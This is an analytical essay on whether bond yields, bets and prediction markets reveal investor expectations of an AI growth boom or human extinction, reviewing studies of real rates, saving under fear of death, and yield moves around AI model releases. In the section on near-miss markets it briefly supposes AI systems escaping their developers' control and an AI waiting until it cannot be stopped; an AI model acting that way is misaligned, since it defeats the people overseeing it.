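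The trader also has to be right about how AI will affect interest rates. Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine trading the same fund with early knowledge of Covid. They would have had to predict the panic, the US Federal Reserve's response, and the later inflation. Another reader suggested that AI might make consumer prices fall. Because TIPS repay at least their original principal, holders would then earn more than the quoted yield suggests, and someone betting against the bonds would do worse. Chow and colleagues called this one of the most interesting comments, but said they would bet against falling prices because central banks try hard to prevent them.

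AI shares avoid much of this trouble. An investor who bought Nvidia early because she expected AI to improve quickly needed others to believe only in higher chip sales, not in 30% growth. A person who expects extinction can make the same trade. If she buys shares for $100 and they reach $300 while the public is still excited about new products, she can sell them and spend the money in the time she thinks is left. Her buyers don't need to share her fears, and may well buy because they don't. Her trading doesn't help the market price extinction, though, because her purchases raise the same share prices that an optimist's would.

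An investor who expects a boom is better placed in each of these trades. When growth takes off, bond yields rise and she is alive to collect. The money is also still useful to her, because people are only somewhat richer after the first year of 30% growth. The ordinary incentive to correct prices therefore works, even if slowly, when markets overlook a boom, but when they overlook extinction it works only if enough other people become frightened in time. If so, low real rates are better evidence that investors do not expect explosive growth soon than that they do not expect extinction.

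Critics sometimes ask people who expect doom why they don't bet against the stock market. Some answer that they don't want to gamble, though for them the trade would be a hedge. Others answer that the end might come too suddenly for anyone to collect, or that they don't know when to expect it. One critic considers such answers too hasty. That criticism is fair if the disaster would frighten investors months in advance or leave survivors. But if extinction would be sudden, the worry about collecting in time seems correct, and not knowing the date also matters because holding the bet costs money every year.

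The essay *Betting on AI risk* proposes asking a bank to design a product for betting on doom. Its hypothetical examples include an "AI Collapse Linked Note" and a swap whose buyer pays regular premiums and collects when a defined event occurs. According to the essay, such products would probably be complicated and expensive. The event would also have to come early enough for the bank to pay and the buyer to spend the money. Such a contract would therefore insure against a warning sign, and its price would depend on how likely investors thought that sign was.

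### Whether people facing doom would spend

In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2026) wrote that he had never met anyone expecting AI doom who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years. He thought such people would obviously borrow this way if they took their own view seriously.

A reader of the 2023 post had already explained why they might not. Card players who are losing sometimes assume that the one card that could save them will come, because nothing they do matters if it doesn't. Similarly, a person who may die with everyone else could plan only for the worlds in which she survives. The reader gave the example of a woman who owns a $1.5 million holiday home when there is an even chance that the Earth will explode tomorrow. A buyer offers her $1 million today for the house, to be handed over the day after tomorrow. If she compares average values,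 she gains $1 million for certain and gives up $750,000, so she should accept. But if she considers what the sale does for her in each outcome, she should refuse, because she gets nothing from it if the world ends and loses $500,000 if it doesn't.

The two calculations use different values for $1 million to someone who has one day to spend it. If the money is worth almost nothing to her, she should refuse. The objection is weaker when people have years to spend the money, but how much weaker depends on how quickly extra spending loses its value to them.

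Another commenter worked out a case. A woman has $5 million to spend over fifty years, or $100,000 a year. She learns that there is a 50% chance that everyone will die in five years' time. She can move spending between years at an interest rate of zero, and the value she gets from consumption follows its logarithm, which corresponds to a risk aversion coefficient of 1. While the danger lasts, each dollar she keeps for later has only an even chance of being used, so she should spend twice as much a year before the five years are up as after:

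5 × $182,000 + 45 × $91,000 ≈ $5 million

Her spending should rise by 82% immediately, but the change would benefit her only as much as consuming about 3% more every year. If she had to pay interest or fees to bring the money forward, she would benefit even less.

The result suggests that people who expect doom but do not borrow may still be sincere, contrary to what Caplan implied, because borrowing would do them little good. But Chow and colleagues' argument relies on people making this adjustment. If adjusting to a 50% chance of extinction within five years brings so little benefit, many people may never do it, and real rates could stay low even in a population that was truly afraid.

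The calculation changes if spending money could reduce the danger. In 2024 Greg Colbourn, who expects AI to cause extinction soon, arranged for €10,000 to go to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. He promised to pay €20,000 plus inflation if he or his heirs were alive at the end of 2027. He wanted the money spent early because it might help prevent extinction. But few people can hope to reduce the risk noticeably with a sum that size.

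### Bets that pay in advance

Nobody could collect on a bet after human extinction, so in Colbourn's arrangement the person who expects survival pays first, and the person who expects doom pays back more if the world still exists. Yudkowsky had suggested a version in 2007. An optimist would pay a pessimist one ounce of gold a year for ten years, and the pessimist would then return two ounces a year for the next ten. Each ounce would come back doubled ten years later, a return of 7.2% a year. Yudkowsky hoped that a market in such contracts would reveal when people expected an apocalypse. Robin Hanson replied that it would only reveal interest rates, which mix beliefs about the future with people's preference for having things sooner, and Yudkowsky conceded.

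Yudkowsky did make such a bet ten years later. Caplan (2017) published the terms on his blog. Caplan paid $100 at once, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for consumer prices, unless unaligned AI has ended the world before 1 January 2030. If biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth", Yudkowsky has lost. Each man's heirs take his place if he dies. The bet runs for almost exactly thirteen years, so the yearly real return is

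(200 / 100)^(1/13) − 1 = 5.5%

Caplan worked out the same figure and said that, for him, the bet was mainly that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. He would have given the same odds on the world ending from any cause, because he could not collect if it ended. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how this differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either.

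Sumner was right about the money. At a real yield of 1%, an inflation-linked bond would have turned Caplan's $100 into about $114 by 2030. If humanity dies out first, the bond and Yudkowsky's promise are both worthless, so the chance of extinction does not affect which one Caplan should choose. If humanity survives, he does better on average with Yudkowsky's promise as long as the chance of being repaid is above 57%.

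Yudkowsky's acceptance is not much more revealing. If he cared equally about spending now and in 2030, and had no cheaper way to borrow, the bet would be worthwhile if he thought doom was more than 50% likely. But if a bank had lent him the same $100 at a real rate of 3%, he would owe about $147 in 2030, so the loan would be better than the bet whatever he believed about AI. He also said he might exploit the two men's betting records by betting that the world would end, since he had just lost two large bets and Caplan had never lost one. He warned readers that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view of his own.

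In 2026 Caplan made a similar bet with Colbourn, paying $250 for a promise of $500, adjusted for inflation, on 1 January 2030. Doubling the money in less than four years means a real return of at least 19% a year. As in the 2017 bet, the pessimist breaks even if the chance of extinction before the repayment date is 50%. That meant an annual risk of about 5% over the full term of the 2017 bet, but it means about 16% over the shorter term of the new one. Caplan reasoned that rapid progress in AI since 2017 should make pessimists more willing to accept such terms.

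A high rate could instead reflect the borrower's lack of alternatives. When forum members told Colbourn that an ordinary loan would have been cheaper than his 2024 bet, he said that banks had refused him because his income was irregular, and that he also wanted to show publicly how seriously he took the danger. Requiring collateral would not help much either. If he had to lock away $500 to guarantee repayment of $250, he would have less to spend before the end than if he had never made the bet.

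People who expect a boom can bet on it and collect their winnings afterward. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan described a bet on whether the next twenty years will bring something that no earlier twenty-year period has. The loser pays an inflation-adjusted amount once the outcome is clear. Caplan agreed to count production that official statistics might miss, such as AIs building things in outer space.

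Odds on a boom still do not translate directly into probabilities. Suppose a bettor thinks a boom has a 50% chance of happening, and expects a dollar to be worth one-tenth as much to her if it does. She will want to win at least $10 for every dollar she stakes. Someone who read those 10-to-1 odds as her forecast would conclude that she gave the boom a 9% chance.

### Refuge tickets and near misses

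Hanson has suggested trading tickets to refuges where some people might survive a catastrophe. A ticket would entitle its holder to a place if the disaster came. Since it provides safety instead of money, it could be worth most when other assets fail. Its price could also indicate how likely buyers think a disaster is. If they would pay $1 million for a place during a disaster but pay $10,000 for a ticket beforehand, that would suggest they see roughly a 1% chance of needing it.

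The estimate needs several corrections. Buyers must trust the shelter's owner to let them in, and their million dollars may mean much less to them during a catastrophe than it does today. Most importantly, the price reflects only disasters that the shelter would survive. A shelter might protect people from a pandemic or a nuclear winter. If investors thought an AI system would kill everyone inside as well, that risk would add nothing to what they would pay for a ticket.

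Stuart Armstrong raised a further objection in *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses*. (Futarchy is Hanson's proposal to let betting markets guide government policy.) He accepted that refuge tickets might allow some people to collect, but he saw a larger problem in how little markets would do to correct people who underestimate the danger. Someone who overestimates it gradually loses money buying protection, while someone who underestimates it loses nothing until the disaster happens, and perhaps not even then.

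Suppose the true risk is 1% a year, so that a year's protection worth $100 in a disaster should cost about $1. An overconfident seller charges 50 cents. There is a 74% chance that no disaster occurs in thirty years. If none does, she has collected $15 for each $100 of yearly protection, has never paid out, and looks like a better forecaster than a rival who charged the correct price and found no customers. Her growing wealth gives her more influence on the price.

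Armstrong preferred markets in near misses. People could bet on how often large meteors pass between the Earth and the Moon, on conventional wars involving nuclear powers, or on accidents in biological laboratories. These events leave survivors and happen repeatedly, so optimists and pessimists would both lose money when they were wrong. For AI, the equivalent might be a bet on how often a system escapes its developers' control. Such a market could estimate that frequency well, but traders would still have no record from which to learn what share of escapes would end in extinction. An AI that waited until it could not be stopped might also produce no near misses.

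### Why prediction-market prices on extinction are not probabilities

Traders in a prediction market buy and sell contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens. If the traders are well informed and the sums are small, the price is usually a reasonable estimate of the event's probability. A price of 30 cents suggests a chance of about 30%, because traders who think the chance is higher will buy and those who think it is lower will sell.

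Only sellers have a financial reason to trade a contract on human extinction. A contract that pays $1 if humanity dies out by 2030 is worthless to a buyer, even one who thinks extinction is 90% likely, because no one would be left to collect. The seller never has to pay, so the price should fall to zero or close to it. If it stays at a few cents, somebody may be buying to make a point, or sellers may not think a few cents is worth tying up their money until 2030.

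Reversing the contract does not help. Suppose it pays $1 if humanity survives until 2030, and a safe bond that pays $1 on the same date costs 90 cents. Both pay in every future in which anyone is alive to be paid, so both should cost 90 cents, whether traders put the chance of extinction at 1% or 50%. It would be wrong to infer a 10% risk of extinction from the contract's price, because the bond sells at the same 10-cent discount.

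Play-money betting sites have the same defect. Players who care about their scores will bet on survival, since nobody would be alive to see that a prediction of extinction was correct. As Yudkowsky pointed out in 2023, a prediction market needs a future observation that traders expect everyone to accept.

One way around this is to bet on an earlier event. A pessimist could bet that the United States will ban new AI data centres before 2030, or that the United States and China will sign a treaty on advanced AI. If she thinks such measures would make survival more likely, she wins in the futures where she is more likely to be alive to spend the money. The price would show how likely traders think the ban or the treaty is, but not how much safer either would make people.

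## Whether growth prospects and fear of death have moved saving and rates before

The interest-rate signal depends on people saving less or borrowing more, both when they expect to be much richer and when they fear that everyone will die. Economists can test both responses without waiting for AI, because growth forecasts have risen and fallen in dozens of countries and millions of people have lived with the fear of a fatal disease or a nuclear war. The evidence on growth includes data on interest rates, while the evidence on fear of death is mostly about saving.

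### Real rates and the growth that followed

In a 2023 paper using data from four countries, Chow and colleagues found that higher real rates generally came before faster economic growth. They measured real rates by the yields on inflation-linked government bonds on the last trading day of each year, starting in 1985 for Britain, 1991 for Canada, 1995 for Australia and 1999 for the United States. They compared these yields with each economy's growth over the next ten years, or over the next 15 or 20 where the records were long enough.

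At the end of 2022 the ten-year real interest rate was 1.6% in the United States and −0.2% in Britain. A line fitted to the data predicted annual growth over the next decade of 2.6% in the United States and 0.7% in Britain, so a real rate one percentage point higher went with growth about one point higher. Chow and colleagues warned against taking these predictions seriously, but pointed out that neither was high enough to allow for an AI boom.

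The sample contains few independent observations. The ten-year comparison for the United States can use 14 year-ends, from 1999 to 2012, but the growth periods that follow them span only 23 years, enough for two decades that don't overlap. The twenty-year comparison has four year-ends, and the growth periods that follow the first and the last share 17 years. Chow and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and that growth in the four countries tends to move together. Over the same period, populations aged and capital may have moved more freely between countries. Either change could have lowered real rates while growth happened to be slowing.

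### Growth forecasts from 89 countries

Their other test uses what forecasters expected, instead of what happened. Consensus Economics, a firm that polls professional forecasters, has collected ten-year forecasts of growth and inflation for 89 countries over about 30 years. Chow and colleagues used them to fit the line

real rate = α + β × expected growth

where β is the number of points by which the ten-year real rate rises when expected growth rises by one point. If the basic rule holds, and nothing else moves growth forecasts and rates together, β is the θ of that rule.

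They measured the real rate with inflation-linked bonds in the fourteen countries that had suitable ones. For the larger group, they subtracted forecast inflation from the yield on ordinary government bonds. They also compared changes in rates with changes in forecasts, and trusted these results more, because a constant error in measuring a country's real rate doesn't affect the measured change. The table gives their estimates of β.

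| What they compared | Inflation-linked bonds, GDP growth | Inflation-linked bonds, consumption growth | Ordinary bonds, GDP growth | Ordinary bonds, consumption growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Changes from one survey to the next | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Changes over two years | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Changes over five years | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

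All sixteen estimates are positive, and all but one are statistically significant at the 5% level. The twelve estimates for changes average 0.53, so a one-point rise in expected growth went with a rise of about half a point in the real rate. But changes in the growth forecasts accounted for only 1% to 10% of the variation in changes in real rates.

One step in the method looks doubtful. Governments that might default pay higher yields, and Chow and colleagues tried to remove this effect using the price of default insurance. They assumed that lenders recover 60% of their money after a default, and calculated

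chance of default within T years = 1 − exp[−S × T / (1 − R)]

where S is the yearly price of the insurance and R is the share recovered. If the insurance costs 1% a year, the chance of default within ten years is 22%, or about 2.5% a year, and they subtracted that yearly chance from the yield. But a lender who recovers 60% loses only 40% in a default, so her expected loss is about 1% a year. The correction seems to take too much off the yields of risky countries. They do report that the results stay significant and keep the same direction when they subtract only the price of the insurance.

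### The missing patent estimates

These comparisons do not show that expected growth causes higher rates. In a recession, forecasters may lower their growth forecasts while the central bank cuts interest rates and nervous investors buy government bonds. Rates and forecasts would then fall together even if nobody changed their saving because of expected growth.

Chow and colleagues proposed using patents to deal with this. Kogan and colleagues (2017) had estimated the value of new patents from how their owners' share prices moved when the patents were announced. A run of valuable patents should raise expected growth for reasons that have little to do with monetary policy or a recession, so if real rates rose afterwards, growth would be the most likely cause.

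The 2023 paper reports that the patents raised both growth and real rates, but its section on them is a single sentence followed by "In progress", with no estimate. The abstract of the December 2024 version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025), as reposted on a finance blog, still states that growth expectations cause higher rates. Andrews and Farboodi describe the evidence in the June 2026 version more cautiously, as a positive correlation. Without an estimate, the patent result is weak evidence, so the case for a causal link rests mainly on the surveys.

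### Studies that find a weak or negative link

Andrews and Farboodi cite several studies as finding a modest or negative relationship between growth and real interest rates, including Hamilton and colleagues (2016), Borio and colleagues (2017), Lunsford and West (2019) and Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing (2024). They note that these studies used shorter-term rates, different measures of expected inflation, or both.

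Maturity matters because central banks move short-term rates in response to booms and slumps. Suppose an economy will grow by 2% a year on average over the next decade. In a slump, the central bank cuts the one-year real rate to −1%, and growth recovers to 4% the following year. In a boom, it raises the rate to 3%, and growth drops to zero. An economist who compared one-year rates with the next year's growth would find that each extra percentage point of interest went with one point less growth, even though the outlook for the decade didn't change. A ten-year yield would have moved much less, but Hamilton and colleagues studied short-term rates.

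The measure of inflation matters because most historical bonds were not indexed to inflation, and nobody recorded what inflation the lenders expected. Chow and colleagues criticise Lunsford and West, Borio and colleagues, and Schmelzing's archival work for estimating expected inflation from past inflation. Suppose prices rose by 10% in the last year of a war, lenders expect 3% in peacetime, and a bond yields 5%. Using past inflation gives a real rate of −5% instead of 2%. If the country then grew quickly as it rebuilt, the data would show a boom following a very low real rate.

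This criticism is fair but explains less than it seems to. Random errors in the real rate would hide a positive link or make it look smaller, but they would not turn it negative unless they were related to growth, as in the wartime example. Better measurement also doesn't always strengthen the link in Chow and colleagues' results. In levels, β is three times as large for inflation-linked bonds as for ordinary ones, but for five-year changes of GDP forecasts it is less than half as large. The two groups also contain different countries, with many more emerging markets in the larger one.

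The evidence from Rogoff and his co-authors is the hardest to answer because it uses long-maturity rates from 1311 to 2022. Schmelzing's earlier estimates showed real rates declining steadily over centuries, including during the industrial revolution, when one might expect a rise if faster growth raises real rates.

Chow and colleagues suggest that governments became safer borrowers over those centuries and people perhaps became more patient, both of which would lower rates. They note that Schmelzing's real rates jump during the Napoleonic wars, when lenders had good reason to fear default. The growth effect would also have been small. Growth in income per person rose from close to zero to perhaps 1.5% a year, and with a β of 0.53 that adds only 0.8 percentage points to the real rate, spread over a century or more. A decline in default risk could easily have hidden it. The long record therefore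 neither supports nor refutes the link between growth and real rates. The evidence that does support it comes from inflation-linked bonds, which go back only to the 1980s.

### Life expectancy and saving

Chow and colleagues reviewed much of the research on how individuals respond to the prospect of death. Baranov and Kohler (2018) studied a new AIDS treatment in Malawi that reached some areas before others. Where people could expect to live longer, they saved more and spent more on education. But the treatment presumably also kept people well enough to work, so they may have saved more because they earned more.

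Ciancio and colleagues (2020) avoided that problem with an experiment, also in Malawi. They gave information about survival to people who were too pessimistic about how long they would live, and those people then put more money into crops and livestock. This is the cleanest test of the link because the information changed their beliefs without changing their health or income. In the United States, Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle (2019) found that people who were pessimistic about their survival saved less than others with similar cognitive ability, social background and attitudes to risk.

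Two more studies measured education, which, like saving, means giving up something now for a benefit later. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) studied people with the gene for Huntington's disease, which reduces life expectancy to around 60. Those who learned early that they had it were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. In Sri Lanka, far fewer women died in childbirth after 1946, and Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney (2009) found that each extra year of life expectancy raised years of schooling by 3%. Fear of death probably affects education more than it would affect the bond market, because a parent can leave her children a bond but not her education.

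### Fear of nuclear war

A nuclear war could kill the children too, so it is a closer parallel. Slemrod (1986), in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, added measures of how threatened the public felt to a standard equation for the American saving rate since the Second World War. One measure was the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* moves closer to midnight when it judges that the danger has grown. Americans saved less when the threat seemed greater. (Chow and colleagues at one point describe this literature as linking fear with higher saving, but the abstracts report lower saving.) Many other things that affect saving, including inflation and taxes, also changed during the Cold War, and a single country's history gives few chances to separate their effects.

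In a second test, *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (Slemrod, 1990) compared 19 OECD countries in 1981–84. After controlling for other influences on saving, the net private saving rate was 4.1 percentage points lower where the share of people who thought a world war likely was ten percentage points higher.

That drop is too large to take at face value. If only a tenth of the population had changed their minds, each of them would have had to cut their saving by 41% of their income. Few households could borrow that much. Perhaps countries where more people called war likely were also more fearful in general, so that everyone saved a little less. But with only 19 countries, it is at least as plausible that some other national difference explains much of the gap.

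Russett and Slemrod, in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, compared individuals instead, using telephone surveys of Americans in April and October 1990 (431 people, according to Chow and colleagues). Those who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving at all, their saving had changed for the worse, and they planned to save less relative to what they already had. Russett and Slemrod allowed for many demographic, economic and psychological differences. Even so, the sort of person who worries about war might also be bad at saving, and a survey can't establish whether the fear or the low saving came first.

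If the effect is real, it weakens one doubt about the interest-rate signal, that people who expect doom would gain too little from changing their saving to bother. Some Americans apparently did save less when they feared nuclear war. But they may have feared losing their savings rather than dying, since a nuclear war could leave many survivors whose banks had been destroyed and whose government could no longer pay its debts.

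Chow and colleagues concede that when some individuals save less, the interest rate for the whole economy need not rise. Slemrod's comparison of countries can't show whether it does, because money moves across borders and a country where people are afraid can borrow from one where they aren't. Fear of war and real rates were both high in the early 1980s, but central banks were then raising rates to bring down inflation, so the period doesn't confirm that fear raises rates.

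### Share prices in the Cuban missile crisis

The missile crisis of October 1962 should be a cleaner test, because the danger passed within two weeks, too quickly for growth prospects or the age of the population to have changed. If bondholders had thought there was a 10% chance that nobody would survive the month, every bond should have lost about 10% of its value. The ten-year yield would have risen by about one percentage point, then fallen back once the Soviet Union agreed to remove its missiles. Ordinary Treasury bonds are good enough for this test, even though inflation-linked bonds did not exist yet, because expected inflation would hardly have moved that much in two weeks.

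However, the two studies of the crisis that Chow and colleagues cite are about share prices. Finer (2021) used intelligence assessments that were secret at the time to sort American companies by how exposed their headquarters were to missiles launched from Cuba. Shares in the more exposed companies fell further. Fear of extinction alone would not produce this pattern, since it lowers the value of all shares by the same percentage. Investors must have been thinking of an attack that would destroy some cities while companies elsewhere survived.

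Burdekin and Siklos (2022) compared daily share prices in the United States, Canada and Mexico during the Cuban missile crisis, and concluded that investors saw very little risk that it would end in nuclear war. They may be right, but share prices would also barely move if investors were frightened and saw no point in selling. Peter Berezin advised his clients to take that approach in 2022.

### From half a point of growth to 28

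The growth evidence comes from small changes. Chow and colleagues compared each survey with the next and left out cases in which expected GDP growth had moved by more than half a percentage point, because real rates are hard to measure in turbulent times. They say the signs of their estimates stay the same with those cases included. A jump from 2% growth to 30% is 56 times as large as the biggest change they kept, so we can't be sure that a line fitted to the small changes continues that far.

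If it does continue, a β of 0.53 means that a certain boom would raise the real rate by about 15 points, not the 28 in the earlier example. If the boom is only possible, the lower number makes little difference to long bonds. Even with a β of 0.53, a bond's payment after thirty years of 30% growth would be worth about 2% of what it would be worth after thirty ordinary years, so a 10% chance of such a boom would raise the thirty-year yield by 0.34 points, compared with 0.35 points when θ is 1. With the lowest estimate in the table, 0.19, the yield would still rise by about 0.26 points. For a thirty-year bond, the size of the link matters less than whether it is positive at all, and the two groups of studies differ on whether it is.

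Past data also give some evidence on whether new goods would cancel the effect, since β should have been about zero if they always had. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, one contributor judged that people still valued extra consumption less as they got richer, although new goods had weakened this tendency. He expected the same in an AI boom and thought most investors would too. If so, low rates would still be some evidence that investors do not foresee such a boom.

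We can't use the survey data to test Maresca's worry that bondholders might not benefit from the boom. Growth in most of these countries raised wages as well as profits, so the people who lent to governments usually shared in it. If AI growth went only to the owners of AI companies, the historical β would be a poor guide.

On the other hand, national data may understate the effect of a worldwide boom. When forecasters become more optimistic about Chile alone, Chileans can borrow from abroad, which limits the rise in Chile's real interest rate. If the whole world expected to be richer, there would be no outside lenders to limit the rise.

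### From one person's death to everyone's

Extinction differs from an individual's death most obviously in that it leaves no heirs. Suppose a woman is saving $100, half for her old age and half for her children. If she learns that she has a 10% chance of dying before she can use the money, her half is worth 10% less to her, but her children's half keeps its full value, so her reason to save weakens by about 5%. If the 10% chance is of extinction, both halves are worth 10% less, and her reason to save weakens by 10%. Studies of individual mortality should therefore understate the effect of a fear of extinction on saving, at least among people who plan to leave money to heirs.

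People may respond less to warnings about AI, however, because they are less sure the warnings are true. The Malawians in the experiment received information about survival where they lived, and a person with the Huntington's gene has a test result. Someone who reads that AI may kill everyone can find other experts who say it won't, and she has no test to take. She may tell a pollster that she is afraid without changing how much she saves.

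Whether the fear shows up in saving or in interest rates also depends on how many people share it. If everyone became frightened at once, the real rate would rise, but total saving might hardly change, because there would be no more to buy than before. If only a few people were frightened, they would save less, as Russett and Slemrod found, but bond yields would barely move because others would lend to them at close to the old rate.

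## What bond yields do when new AI models are released

Growth surveys and Cold War saving rates are only indirect evidence of how investors would respond to transformative AI. Andrews and Farboodi looked for a response to AI itself by measuring how US government bond yields changed around the dates when leading companies released new models. They reasoned that investors learn something from these releases about how fast AI is improving. Under the basic rule, news that transformative AI is closer than expected should raise long-term yields, whether investors expect a boom or fear extinction. In the July 2026 version of the study, yields instead fell by more than ten basis points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks.

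Bond prices rise when yields fall, and a drop of ten basis points raises the price of a thirty-year zero-coupon bond by about 3%. Some summaries get the direction wrong. MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI* correctly reports that yields fell, but it also says that bond prices fell, when investors were actually paying more for distant payments after the releases. Andrews told MIT Sloan he had thought that if they found anything, it might be rising growth expectations, and that he found the decline in yields "very, very surprising".

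### Thirty release dates

Andrews and Farboodi chose Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI because their models ranked most consistently near the top of Arena, a website where people compare answers from pairs of models. They counted major updates to each company's main series, from the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 to GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. This gave them thirty dates, with one in 2022, six in 2023, seven in 2024 and sixteen in 2025.

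They tracked yields over two windows, one running from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after, and the other from 30 before to 30 after. The windows start before the release because news of a model can leak. METR, which evaluates AI models, had access to GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did. The yields come from curves that the Federal Reserve fits to market prices, and they cover ordinary Treasury bonds of up to thirty years and TIPS of up to twenty.

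The windows overlap too much for a simple average of the yield changes. Thirty windows of 61 trading days add up to 1,830 days, but the whole period has only about 800. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-5 two days later, so a simple average would count most of that summer's yield changes twice.

To deal with this, they adopted a regression from Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, which had extended an earlier version of their study. It treats each day's change in yield as a sum:

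change in yield on a given day = α_j for each nearby release + unexplained change

Here j is the number of trading days since that release, and is negative before the release. The day between the two August releases was one day after Claude Opus 4.1 and one day before GPT-5, so its predicted change is α₁ + α₋₁. If yields typically fall by one basis point the day after a release and by two the day before, the regression predicts a fall of three. The regression finds the values of α that best fit all the daily changes. Their sum over the window is the total change that accompanies a typical release.

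This correction fully solves the problem only if every release has the same effect and the effects are additive. Investors probably learned different amounts from GPT-5 and Grok 4.1. Andrews and Farboodi accept that when effects differ, their estimates mix the effects of different days, but they think an imperfect correction is better than none.

### Could the fall be luck?

Yields move for many reasons, so any thirty dates would show some average change. The permutation test measures how large that change tends to be by picking thirty trading days at random, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and running the regression on them. It does this 5,000 times. If 100 of the random sets show a fall at least as large as the real one, a fall of that size has about a 2% chance of arising by luck. The test then doubles this figure to give a p-value of 0.04, because an equally large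 rise would also have counted as a finding. Economists usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, and marginally significant if it is between 0.05 and 0.10.

The permutation test assumes that companies choose their release dates independently, although one company's release may lead another to release sooner. The time-shift test avoids that assumption by keeping the release dates fixed and shifting the whole series of yields one trading day at a time, up to 199 days in each direction. If releases affect yields, yields should fall unusually far around release dates when the series is unshifted. This test assumes that daily yield changes follow the same statistical pattern throughout. It also requires 199 trading days of data after the last release, so Andrews and Farboodi had to leave out the eight release dates after 7 July 2025.

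Each test produces twelve p-values, one for each of seven Treasury maturities and five TIPS maturities. With that many, one may well look significant by chance. The corrected p-values in the table allow for this by comparing the most extreme change among the twelve with the most extreme change in each random or shifted set.

| Releases | Permutation, 15 days | Permutation, 30 days | Time shift, 15 days | Time shift, 30 days |
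|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 that brought AI forecasts forward | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 that pushed AI forecasts back | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

For all thirty releases, only one of the four results is significant at the 5% level, and neither 30-day result is significant at the 10% level. Longer windows take in more unrelated news, which makes the estimates noisier, but Andrews and Farboodi prefer the 30-day window. Their rule for combining the two windows is to double the smaller p-value, which gives 0.078 for the permutation test and 0.16 for the time-shift test. The evidence that yields fall around the average release is therefore suggestive at best, and the stronger claim concerns the seventeen releases in the second row.

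The timing of the decline is also odd. Kung, Lustig and Paron say that yields fall on the days when companies release new models, but the decline starts 10 to 15 trading days earlier. Leaks might explain this, although METR's early access to GPT-4.5 began only a week before its release. Björkegren notes that a betting market on the release date of GPT-5 began to move four days in advance, but adds that information about the model's quality had been gradually emerging for months. Either bond investors learn about new models two or three weeks early, or something else lowers yields in those weeks.

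### Good and bad news about AI progress

Some releases disappoint, so Andrews and Farboodi separated good news about the speed of progress from bad. They used the forecasting site Metaculus, where more than 1,900 people have predicted when the first general AI system will appear. To count as general, a single system must pass a demanding Turing test, have general robotic abilities and do well on tests of knowledge. They classed a release as good news if the median predicted date moved closer between 15 days before the release and 15 days after it. By this measure, seventeen releases were good news and thirteen were bad.

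Yields fell clearly around the seventeen releases and showed no significant change around the other thirteen. This doesn't prove that the two groups differ, because an estimate from thirteen releases is noisy and could miss a real decline. A further test addresses this by ranking all thirty releases by how far the forecast moved and by how far yields moved, then comparing the rankings. Over 15 days, the more a release brought the forecast forward, the more yields tended to fall. The correlation between the rankings was 0.61 for ten-year TIPS, where 1 would be a perfect match, with a corrected p-value of 0.003. Over 30 days, it was only 0.22, with a corrected p-value of 0.441.

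The 15-day result is probably less certain than 0.003 suggests, because the test counts releases with overlapping windows as independent evidence. xAI released Grok 4.1 on 17 November 2025 and Google released Gemini 3 Pro the next day. Their windows share 30 of 31 trading days, so the yield and forecast changes must be nearly the same for both. The 2025 releases include several such pairs.

If faster progress lowers yields, slower progress should presumably raise them. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the thirteen releases were not really bad news. Metaculus also has a forecast of the probability that AI will match human intelligence before 2040. This probability rose around three of the thirteen releases and fell around one, with an average gain of 0.5 percentage points. It rose around seven of the seventeen releases and fell around one, with an average gain of 1.3 points. Investors may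 have cared more about what AI will eventually be able to do than about the date of one milestone.

The explanation is plausible, but little evidence supports it. By autumn 2023 forecasters already put the probability of human-level AI by 2040 above 95%, so it could hardly rise further. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that almost all the movement comes from releases in 2022 and 2023, which account for only two of the thirteen.

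### Extinction, abundance or growth

The fall in real yields could reflect slower expected growth, a smaller chance of extinction or post-scarcity abundance, or more precautionary saving. Andrews and Farboodi tried to narrow this down with their ratio test, in which the chance of extinction or abundance cancels out. They compared an ordinary Treasury bond with a TIPS, each making a single payment in h years:

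price ratio = [(1 + Treasury yield) / (1 + TIPS yield)]^(−h)

Suppose a twenty-year Treasury bond yields 4.5% and a twenty-year TIPS yields 2.3%, so the Treasury bond costs 65.3% as much as the TIPS. If both yields fall by ten basis points, the ratio stays at about 65.3%, as it would if extinction became less likely. If the Treasury yield falls by 15 basis points and the TIPS yield by ten, the ratio rises to 65.9%, and investors must also have changed their minds about something else.

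The ratio rose at longer maturities around the real releases. A change in the chance of extinction or abundance therefore can't be the full explanation, and lower expected inflation is the most likely additional cause. Andrews and Farboodi write that they "strongly reject" the idea that only the chance of an extreme outcome had changed. But their chart better supports their own description of the rise as "marginally significant" from nine years onwards, with the significance increasing at longer maturities.

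Even a decisive result would not rule out reduced fear of extinction as a cause of the fall in TIPS yields. Investors could have come to expect less inflation and, separately, to fear extinction less. Lower expected inflation would then raise the ratio, while the reduced fear of extinction caused the entire fall in yields. The test can only rule out extinction and abundance as the sole cause of both movements.

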